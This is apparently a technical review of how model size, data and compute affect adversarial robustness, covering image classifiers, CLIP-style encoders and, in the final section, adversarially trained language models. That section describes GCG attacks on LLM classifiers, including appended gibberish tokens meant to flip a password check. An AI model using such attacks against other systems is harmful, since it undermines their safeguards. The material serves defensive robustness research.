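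Results from other groups show a similar pattern on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. One method that uses no extra images reached 56.26% with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Another, which uses a million synthetic images, improved from 60.73% with a WideResNet-28-10 to 64.20% with a WideResNet-70-16. The second gain is more than twice the first, as one would expect if the amount of data limits what a larger network can learn. However, the two increases in model size are not quite the same.

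### A law for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues designed their 2024 sweep to separate these influences. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once, so the number of training images $D$ is also the number of adversarial examples. The attack always used ten PGD steps, so compute per example grew only with model size. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size to the dataset size.

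The images came from seven sources of different quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one runs real and generated images through a standard recognition network, records its internal features, and summarizes each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

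A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets match on both statistics. The worst source, with an FID of 35.54, was a diffusion model that made each image by removing noise in only five steps. The same model with 20 steps reached 1.82, and the best source reached 1.65.

The law they fitted predicts the loss under attack from size, data and quality:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

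The first term is the part of the loss that a larger model would remove, the second is the part that more data would remove, and $E'$ is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the exponents for model size and data, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at 0.24 and 0.23, the coefficients $A$ and $B$ at 6.69 and 9.89, and the quality exponents $\zeta$ and $\epsilon$ at −0.28 and 0.16. With perfect images, $E'$ equals $E$, which is 0.48. $E'$ is 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.74 at an FID of 14.26, so poor images leave a high loss no matter how many are used.

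Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five basic constants to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to runs on three other sources. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two held-out sources. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, on which networks stop improving sooner, so they fitted a second formula in which low image quality limits the benefit of more data. The second formula described all seven sources.

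### The best split of a compute budget

Training compute in this setup is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

and the error was never more than 1% across over 9,000 measurements. The constant is much larger than the 6 in the rule for language models. One reason is the attack, which brings each training iteration to 27 forward passes. The other is that a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, while a language model needs 2 per parameter for each token.

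For a fixed budget, every increase in $N$ has to come out of $D$. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives the compute-optimal size and amount of data:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{a}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{b}$$

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

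At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more data. The fit gives $a = 0.48$ and $b = 0.52$, so with ten times the compute, the model should be $10^{0.48}$, or 3.0, times as large and the dataset $10^{0.52}$, or 3.3, times as large.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used a simpler method, which gave somewhat different exponents. For each source of images, they found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, then tracked how the model size and amount of data in these runs changed as compute grew.

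| Image quality and method | a | b | Model growth for tenfold compute | Data growth for tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID 35.54, best runs | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| FID 1.76, best runs | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.6 times | 2.7 times |
| FID 1.76, fitted formula | 0.48 | 0.52 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |

When image quality is low, adding more images helps little, so most new compute should go into a larger model. As quality improves, the best split of compute between model size and data approaches the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models in 2022. The fitted formula cannot capture this shift because it uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every quality level.

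Along the compute-optimal path, larger models train on more adversarial examples. This is not evidence that they are less sample-efficient, because they also end up more robust, and sample efficiency has to be compared at a fixed loss.

### The exchange rate between model size and data

Suppose a model is $\omega_N$ times the compute-optimal size. Bartoldson and colleagues derive the factor $\omega_D$ by which its data must change for the loss to stay the same. At the optimum, the size term of the loss is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and their equation simplifies to

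$$\omega_D = \Big[\,1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(\omega_N^{-\alpha} - 1\big)\Big]^{-1/\beta}$$

Total compute changes by $\omega_N \times \omega_D$. Putting in the published constants gives the following rates.

| Model size relative to the optimum | Adversarial examples needed | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |
| one half | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
| **optimum** | **1** | **1** |
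| double | 0.55 times | 1.10 times |
| four times | 0.35 times | 1.4 times |
| eight times | 0.25 times | 2.0 times |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a half-sized model needs about 10% more compute, which would mean 2.2 times the data. This differs slightly from the table, probably because the constants were rounded.

Larger models are more sample-efficient at every size in the table, but more compute-efficient only up to the optimal size. A model of the optimal size needs less than half as many adversarial examples as a model half as large, and about a tenth less compute. Doubling the size again reduces the number of examples by another 45% but requires 10% more compute.

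In terms of the exponent $s$, where the number of examples needed falls as $N^{-s}$, the law gives

$$s = \frac{\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha}}{\beta B'\,D^{-\beta}}$$

At the optimum, $s$ equals 1, the break-even value for compute. It averages about 1.2 between half the optimal size and the optimum, 0.86 between the optimum and twice that size, and 0.5 between four and eight times the optimum, and it keeps falling toward zero. Even an infinitely large model would need about 5% of the examples that the optimal model needs, which resembles the minimum that Schmidt and colleagues proved for their simplified task. A model smaller than about a twentieth of the optimal size can't reach the target with any amount of data.

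The optimal model size depends on the target. Halving the gap between the current loss and $E'$ takes a model 18 times as large, 20 times as much data and about 370 times the compute. The next table shows how to reach three levels of robust accuracy with the least compute, using images of FID 1.65. It uses the published constants and a linear conversion from loss to accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their runs. Accuracy here means accuracy under their 40-step PGD test, not AutoAttack.

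| Target accuracy | Optimal parameters | Adversarial examples | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 million | 18 million | $9 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 70% | 64 million | 200 million | $1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 80% | 15 billion | 58 billion | $7 \times 10^{24}$ |

A network with 79 million parameters is about 12 times larger than necessary for the first target and about 190 times smaller than the network that needs the least compute for the last. So whether a larger model saves compute depends on how robust it has to be. The model size in the last row is extrapolated far beyond the largest network in the sweep.

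The rates for small models may be too favorable, because the law doesn't account for how the smallest networks underfit large datasets. These networks did worse than the formula predicted, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it without the runs in which a network with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images. Including those runs barely changed the constants, but the formula will still understate how much data a very small model needs. An undersized model can still be the better choice if it will be used heavily. At half the optimal size, a model takes about a tenth more compute to train but half as much to classify each image.

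### Training runs that tested the law

Bartoldson and colleagues compared their runs with a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023. That network has 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 71.07% that Peng and colleagues got the same year with a modified version of the design. All the fits implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its compute budget and had seen too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters would be optimal for the same budget, trained one, and got 71.59%.

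The compute formula implies that, with equal budgets, the small network trained on about 340 million adversarial examples and the large one on about 100 million. The exchange rate implies that the large network would have needed about 130 million examples, and therefore about 30% more compute, to match the small one. The large network was thus more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient.

The two groups' synthetic images differed, as well as their model sizes and data, and Bartoldson and colleagues drew theirs from three high-quality sources. But they also trained intermediate sizes at Wang and colleagues' budget, and accuracy fell as the networks got larger, as the law predicts. Another of their runs matched the earlier result with 20% less training compute.

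The best network in "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and the real CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It used about seven times as much compute as the 79-million-parameter network and scored 2.1 points higher under AutoAttack.

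That result still leads RobustBench. The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, modifies the same network after training so that small variations in its internal features have less effect. It scores higher than the original under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, and the leaderboard ranks models by their lowest known accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 threat model in July 2026, and none was more recent than 2024.

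Progress outside the leaderboard has been modest as well. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reached 72.03% with a vision transformer, using 50 million synthetic images and an extra loss that pulls the classifier's internal features toward those of a diffusion model. Without that loss, the same transformer reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WideResNet trained for the same number of epochs with the same number of synthetic images. The constants in a law fitted to WideResNets may therefore not apply to other architectures.

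Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a higher figure, 76.11%, for a small network that adds random noise to each image and then filters it, but they used a reduced version of AutoAttack. The model would not qualify for the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), which excludes defenses with any randomness because these often only make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much.

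### Why the two fits differ

Debenedetti and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at fairly similar estimates of how much additional compute improves robustness, although the former concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient route to robustness and the latter used scaling laws to set a record. The increase from 71.59% to 73.71% for seven times the compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015 in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, close to their published 0.01. At that level, Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points for tenfold compute, a relative gain of 4%, compared with 2.3% under Debenedetti and colleagues' formula.

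The larger disagreement is about the level of accuracy, and much of it comes from the data. The best network in the first study reached 60.14%. Even that study's runs with synthetic data used only about a million distinct images, repeated many times. A WideResNet-70-16 trained this way for 400 epochs reached 59.92%. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs with 50 million better synthetic images and reached 70.69%. By the first study's formula, five times the compute should have added one percentage point, but the actual difference was almost eleven.

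Part of that difference comes from an unexplained gap in replication. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with a setup copied from Gowal and colleagues, who reported 63.58% for it in 2021. Debenedetti's team checked their code and settings repeatedly but never found the reason. Under their own formula, the gap is equivalent to a nearly 400-fold difference in compute. Because an unexplained implementation detail can matter that much, an exponent fitted to the best of 320 varied recipes is a rough guide at most.

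The first study's formula is a pure power law for accuracy, which has no ceiling and would eventually exceed 100%, while the later study's formula includes a term for loss that remains at any scale. The first study's runs span only two orders of magnitude of compute, too few to reveal a plateau. Its compute axis also mixes very different uses of compute, since extra attack steps or repeated passes over the same images can put a run in a higher bin. The later study held the attack fixed and almost always used new images, so its estimates are the better guide to the effect of model size.

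### The predicted plateau and invalid images

The conversion from loss to accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited compute and perfect images, $L$ falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%. The second formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, which covers all seven sources, has a minimum loss of 0.52 and implies that accuracy levels off at about 87%. With the best synthetic images they had, accuracy levels off at about 84% by the first formula and 79% by the second. By the second formula, no network trained on those images could reach the 80% target in the table above.

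Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. That is some 700 million times the compute of their best run, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Based on the published constants, the network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion images. These estimates assume 2024 methods, and a better training algorithm or architecture would change the constants.

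The extrapolation to perfect images also assumes that FID measures what makes synthetic images useful for training. Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data helps. They point to earlier evidence that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on diffusion images need fewer internal dimensions to tell the classes apart. If this is why such images help, an FID of zero may not be the relevant limit.

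A ceiling below 100% could be an artifact of the fit, or some attacked images may no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research group to classify the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

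An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges recognized it, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had misled the network and most of the people into the same wrong answer, for instance by giving a horse the features of a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognize. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

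The human figure is close to the 89.8% plateau, but this is weak confirmation because it comes from only three colleagues who knew the dataset, and the plateau moves by three points depending on the formula. The images were also difficult before the attack. Accuracy on them was about 25% higher then, which still leaves several hundred errors, so roughly a third of the human mistakes would have occurred without any attack. AutoAttack had also optimized the images to fool the network rather than people.

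Invalid images show that part of the remaining error is unrelated to model size. They can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse image that looks equally like a dog after the ten-step attack they used for training. A network trained on such an image still learns to label it a horse, and neither a larger model nor more examples of this kind would correct the label.

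## Single large training runs on web-scale image data

The CIFAR-10 sweeps stopped at a few hundred million parameters and used images only 32 pixels wide. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvXL, a training recipe for vision transformers. The largest AdvXL model has a billion parameters and was trained on a collection of more than a billion web photographs. It kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The previous record was 59.6%. The usual cap for ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 cap, so these figures aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones.

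Runs this large take so much compute that most settings have been tried only once. Model size, data and training length also often changed together, so the results alone don't show how much model size contributed. Some pairs of runs differ in fewer ways and give a better indication of its effect.

### Small images and weak attacks first

AdvXL trains a model in two stages, a long one with examples that take little compute and a short one with examples that take more. During pretraining, images are only 112 pixels wide and the attack takes a single step of 4/255, the largest perturbation allowed. A vision transformer's compute grows roughly with the number of patches in the image. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 112-pixel image has 49 patches, a quarter of the 196 in a 224-pixel image. Fine-tuning then uses 224-pixel images and three attack steps. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the schedule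 as coarse-to-fine for the images and weak-to-strong for the attacks.

In the baseline run, pretraining uses 256 million adversarial examples and fine-tuning uses 38.4 million. Each fine-tuning example takes about seven times as much compute as a pretraining example, so fine-tuning accounts for about half the total compute. In the largest runs, which pretrain on 5.12 billion examples, fine-tuning accounts for less than a tenth.

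Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles them in the same way as CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to match images with their captions. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector $h^T$, and the image encoder turns each photograph into a vector $h^I$ of the same length. For photograph $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right]$$

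where $\tau$ is a learned constant. The loss is low when the photograph's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. The attack alters the photograph to raise this loss, for example by moving a picture of a beach toward a caption about a kitchen. The text encoder is already trained and stays frozen, so only the image encoder learns. Three sizes of text encoder gave almost identical robust accuracy, between 62.2% and 62.3%.

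To choose the recipe, Wang, Li and colleagues varied one part of it at a time on ImageNet-1K with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Recipe | Pretraining compute (AdvXL = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvXL (112 pixels, one step, then three)** | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pretraining at 224 pixels | 4 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
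| Pretraining at 160 pixels | 2 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Pretraining at 96 pixels | 0.7 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, a random quarter of the patches | 1 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| 224 pixels, one block with a quarter of the patches | 1 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Three-step pretraining | 2 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| One-step fine-tuning | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| No fine-tuning | 1 | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cuts pretraining compute to a quarter and lowers robust accuracy by 2 points. Dropping patches saves as much compute but lowers accuracy more, presumably because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene. Three-step pretraining takes twice the compute of one-step pretraining without improving robustness. One-step training can leave a network vulnerable to attacks with more steps, but the three-step fine-tuning seems to correct this here. Fine-tuning raises robust accuracy by 13.2 points,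 and spending the same compute on longer pretraining gave much worse results.

All of these tests used the smallest model and the smallest dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues pretrained the larger ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 with two attack steps instead of one, so the training recipe changed with model size.

### Returns from size, data and longer training

They then applied the recipe to larger models and three larger datasets. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labeled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion captioned images. Every run ended with fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

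| Model | Pretraining data | Adversarial examples | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 294 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 294 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 294 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 294 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
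| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.16 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

ViT-L has about 304 million parameters. The paper lists the same number for ViT-H/14, but its compute figures are consistent with the usual 632 million.

The gains per tenfold increase in compute vary widely:

| Change | Compute | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
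| ViT-B to ViT-L, ImageNet-1K | 3.4 times | 2.2 points | 4.1 points |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, ImageNet-1K | 3.4 times | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, ImageNet-21K | 2.4 times | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
| ViT-L, longer training on ImageNet-21K | 2.0 times | 2.2 points | 7.3 points |
| ViT-H, from ImageNet-21K to longer training on DataComp-1B | 4.8 times | 7.7 points | 11.4 points |

On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H/14 gained almost nothing over ViT-L/16, despite using more than three times the compute on the same number of adversarial examples. On ImageNet-21K, the same increase in model size added 2.2 points. This fits the theory and the CIFAR-10 sweeps, in which a larger model needs more distinct data before its size helps. Pretraining ViT-L/16 on the more varied ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K also raised its robust accuracy by 1.4 points, with the same number of examples and no extra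 compute.

The ImageNet-21K runs allow a rough estimate of the examples and compute each model needs to reach the same result. With 827 million adversarial examples, ViT-H/14 reached 60.5% and ViT-L/16 reached 58.3%. Tripling the length of ViT-L/16's pretraining had already raised its result by 2.2 points. If tripling it again added another 2.2 points, ViT-L/16 would also reach 60.5%, with about 2.5 billion examples and 8.4 units of compute, compared with 8.1 for ViT-H/14. The larger model would then need a third of the examples and about the same compute. The estimate is fragile because each figure comes from one run and ViT-H/14 also pretrained on smaller images with an extra attack step. If returns diminish, ViT-L/16 would need more compute than estimated here.

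Two runs in the table also used similar compute. ViT-L/16 on LAION-400M scored 1.7 points higher than ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-21K, with 9% more compute. The smaller model trained on three times as many adversarial examples, drawn from a much larger collection of photographs. The effects of data variety and number of examples can't be separated from this pair, but a larger model was clearly not the best use of that budget.

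The best architecture changed with scale. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, scored 54.2%, against 52.5% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. With larger versions of both and LAION-400M, the vision transformer scored higher, at 62.2% against 58.5%.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw no saturation up to 5.12 billion pretraining examples. However, only one run in this comparison went beyond 2.6 billion, so a gradual flattening would be hard to detect.

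### The compute behind the ImageNet record

ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 were trained on DataComp-1B with 84-pixel images. After the usual fine-tuning, both went through a brief additional stage of 6.4 million examples at 336 pixels. The table compares them with the earlier Swin transformers, which Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 with three-step attacks at full resolution.

| Model | Parameters | Adversarial examples | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
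|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 88 million | 384 million | 2.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 384 million | 5.3 | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 632 million | 5.16 billion | 39.6 | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 1.01 billion | 5.16 billion | 63.4 | 71.0% |

ViT-g/14 used 12 times the compute of Swin-L and 13 times as many adversarial examples, and scored 11.4 points higher, a gain of 10.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points per tenfold increase on CIFAR-10, at a similar accuracy but under the stronger 8/255 attack.

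Within each pair, both models trained on the same number of adversarial examples, and the larger model is more robust. Swin-L beats Swin-B by 3.4 points for 2.2 times the compute, or 9.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. ViT-g/14 beats ViT-H/14 by 1.2 points for 1.6 times the compute, or 5.9 points per tenfold increase. The second difference is uncertain because AutoAttack ran on only 5,000 test images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, and each model had only one training run. These pairs come closest to isolating the effect of size, and they suggest that larger models get more robustness from a given number of examples. They don't show whether larger models are more compute-efficient, because no one trained the smaller model in each pair for longer to match the larger model's compute.

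The published compute totals match a count of one forward pass per attack step and one per weight update, with a multiplication and an addition together counted as one operation. Including backward passes and counting each multiplication and addition separately raises the totals by a factor of 4.5 to 5. The ViT-g/14 run then comes to about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, only about twice the compute of Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 run. It used so little compute because its images were only 84 × 84 pixels, or 36 patches each.

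Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on the same number of examples at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute. That estimate fits 336-pixel images; for 224-pixel images, the factor would be about nine. Both figures compare runs with equal numbers of examples, not equal robustness, and without a full-resolution, strong-attack run, we can't know how much robustness the shortcuts lost at this scale.

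The models were also robust to types of perturbation not used in training. ViT-g/14 reached 70.4% accuracy under perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model. Under perturbations with an ℓ1 norm of at most 75, it reached 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

The 71.0% result is still well above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel examined the 30 ImageNet entries in July 2026 and found robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. The ten most robust averaged 77.9% on clean images, while ViT-g/14 scores 83.9%.

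### Adversarial training from scratch on captions

AdvXL's record models ended their training on ImageNet labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a robust replacement for CLIP, without that step. ΔCLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with text vectors for the class names. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on the benchmark's labels. Earlier robust versions of CLIP started from OpenAI's finished model and added a short round of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

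ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 that trained on DataComp-1B in three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Cap | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The training took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Counting patches and passes gives an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs for the image encoder, nearly twice the compute of AdvXL's largest run. The third stage has 2% of the examples but uses almost a fifth of the compute.

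Under attacks capped at 4/255, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-1K, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, the best fine-tuned rival, and 35.4% for FARE, another fine-tuned model. This comparison favors the fine-tuned models, because they had trained on ImageNet-1K images. Clean accuracy was nearly equal for ΔCLIP (74.8%) and TeCoA (74.9%). On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP kept 88.0% under attack and FARE kept 12.7%. ΔCLIP did worse on one dataset, the EuroSAT satellite images, where it kept 5.0% and FARE kept 11.1%. Each score under attack comes from 1,000 images, so an error of one or two points is likely, but most of the gaps are far larger.

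Model size is only one of many differences behind these results. ΔCLIP has about twice as many parameters as the ViT-L/14 models it is compared with, and it takes 336-pixel images rather than 224-pixel ones. Its training also added synthetic captions to the original ones and included a captioning loss. The amount of adversarial training differs most. FARE's fine-tuning makes two passes over ImageNet-1K, or 2.6 million adversarial examples, while ΔCLIP trained on 5.76 billion, over 2,000 times as many.

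Fine-tuning takes far less compute by every measure. It uses at most a few percent of the compute of CLIP's original training, since its two passes cover less than 1% as many images as a single pass over the original 400 million pairs. ΔCLIP uses adversarial training for its pretraining, which takes about 2.7 times the compute of ordinary training on the same images. But fine-tuning reaches much lower robustness, and none of these experiments shows what it would take to bring a fine-tuned model up to 60%.

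### Encoders of equal size

Later work helps separate the effects of model size and the amount of adversarial training by connecting different robust image encoders to the same language model. These studies usually use LLaVA, an open assistant that describes images and answers questions about them. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA was about twice as robust at writing captions with AdvXL's encoders as with fine-tuned CLIP encoders, but the AdvXL encoders were also much larger.

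In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared a ViT-L/14 that had web-scale adversarial pretraining and no ImageNet fine-tuning with a version of FARE retrained at the same size and image resolution. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Ordinary LLaVA averages about 100 on clean images. The attack combined several runs of PGD, with perturbations capped at 8/255.

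| Image encoder | Size | Caption score under attack | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, fine-tuned on ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| Web-scale adversarial pretraining | ViT-L/14 | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| AdvXL with ImageNet fine-tuning | ViT-H/14 | 32.9 | 21.3% |
| AdvXL with ImageNet fine-tuning | ViT-g/14 | 34.4 | 22.4% |

At equal size, web-scale adversarial pretraining adds 28.6 points to the caption score. Going from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 adds 1.5 points. A ViT-H/14 without ImageNet fine-tuning scores 44.2, which is 2.7 points more than the ViT-L/14, so most of the advantage comes from the adversarial pretraining and its data. The ViT-L/14 beats the AdvXL ViT-g/14, which is three times as large, apparently because fine-tuning on ImageNet labels weakens the link between images and language. The scores come from 500 images per dataset, so the small differences between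 model sizes are less certain than the large difference between training methods.

A robust encoder also makes further adversarial training possible. When Malik, Naseer and Khan adversarially trained a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues also got a model that failed completely. When they started from ΔCLIP instead, they obtained Δ²LLaVA, which answered 52.4% of questions correctly on one benchmark under an 8/255 attack, compared with 41.1% without the extra training. This took a day and a half on 32 GPUs, far less compute than ΔCLIP's pretraining. Counting only the adversarial examples in this last stage would greatly overstate Δ²LLaVA's efficiency, because most of its robustness came from the web-scale pretraining.

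Other recent projects use lighter methods. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, fine-tuned only the image encoder of a 20-billion-parameter model, InternVL 3.5, to make it more robust. Longer reasoning then improved its accuracy on attacked images, but did little for the original model. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also uses short fine-tuning, but with web images and their captions instead of ImageNet labels, which worked better than the standard approach. Synthetic images are another source of data. However, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, found that the loss can oscillate during large-scale training on ImageNet, which can lead the model to overfit to the attacks it trains on.

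## Adversarial training of language models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

The main evidence on language models comes from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained Pythia models spanning a 1,500-fold range of sizes, as well as models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. All of these models were already pretrained, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, so all three yardsticks apply.

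The project appeared first as a blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), then as a preprint, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), and then as a conference paper in 2025. The training recipe changed across these versions, and so did the conclusion about whether bigger models learn faster.

### Six two-way choices

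Howe and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that scores two labels. They then fine-tune the model on 20,000 examples of one task.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | Above 85% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | Above 85% |
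| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | Above 85% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | Above 85% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | Below 75% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | Below 75% |

Classification makes it easier to compare model sizes fairly because every answer is either right or wrong. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful, and a small chatbot may fail to give dangerous help only because it knows too little. The attack also leaves the correct label unchanged. In one PasswordMatch example, the system password is "spinodal", the user types "distraught", and ten tokens of gibberish follow. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should ignore anything after the user's password and still deny access. The two artificial tasks are constructed so that the attack cannot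 change the correct label, and the team checked a random sample of examples from the other tasks by hand.

Pythia models also share their pretraining data and training procedure, so they differ mainly in size. They differ by chance too, because each size was pretrained only once. In the blog post, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints from the last 3% of pretraining and found large differences in robustness between them. Such chance differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold.

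Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on most tasks, but not reliably. In the preprint, a ten-iteration GCG attack on the film-review task succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength.

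### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifiers and proceeds in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Run GCG against the current model on 200 training examples.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool that grows throughout training.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from this pool and the clean training set, and train on them once.
4. Save a checkpoint for later testing.

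The clean examples are there because a model trained only on attacked ones forgets its original task, as one of the researchers explained in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*

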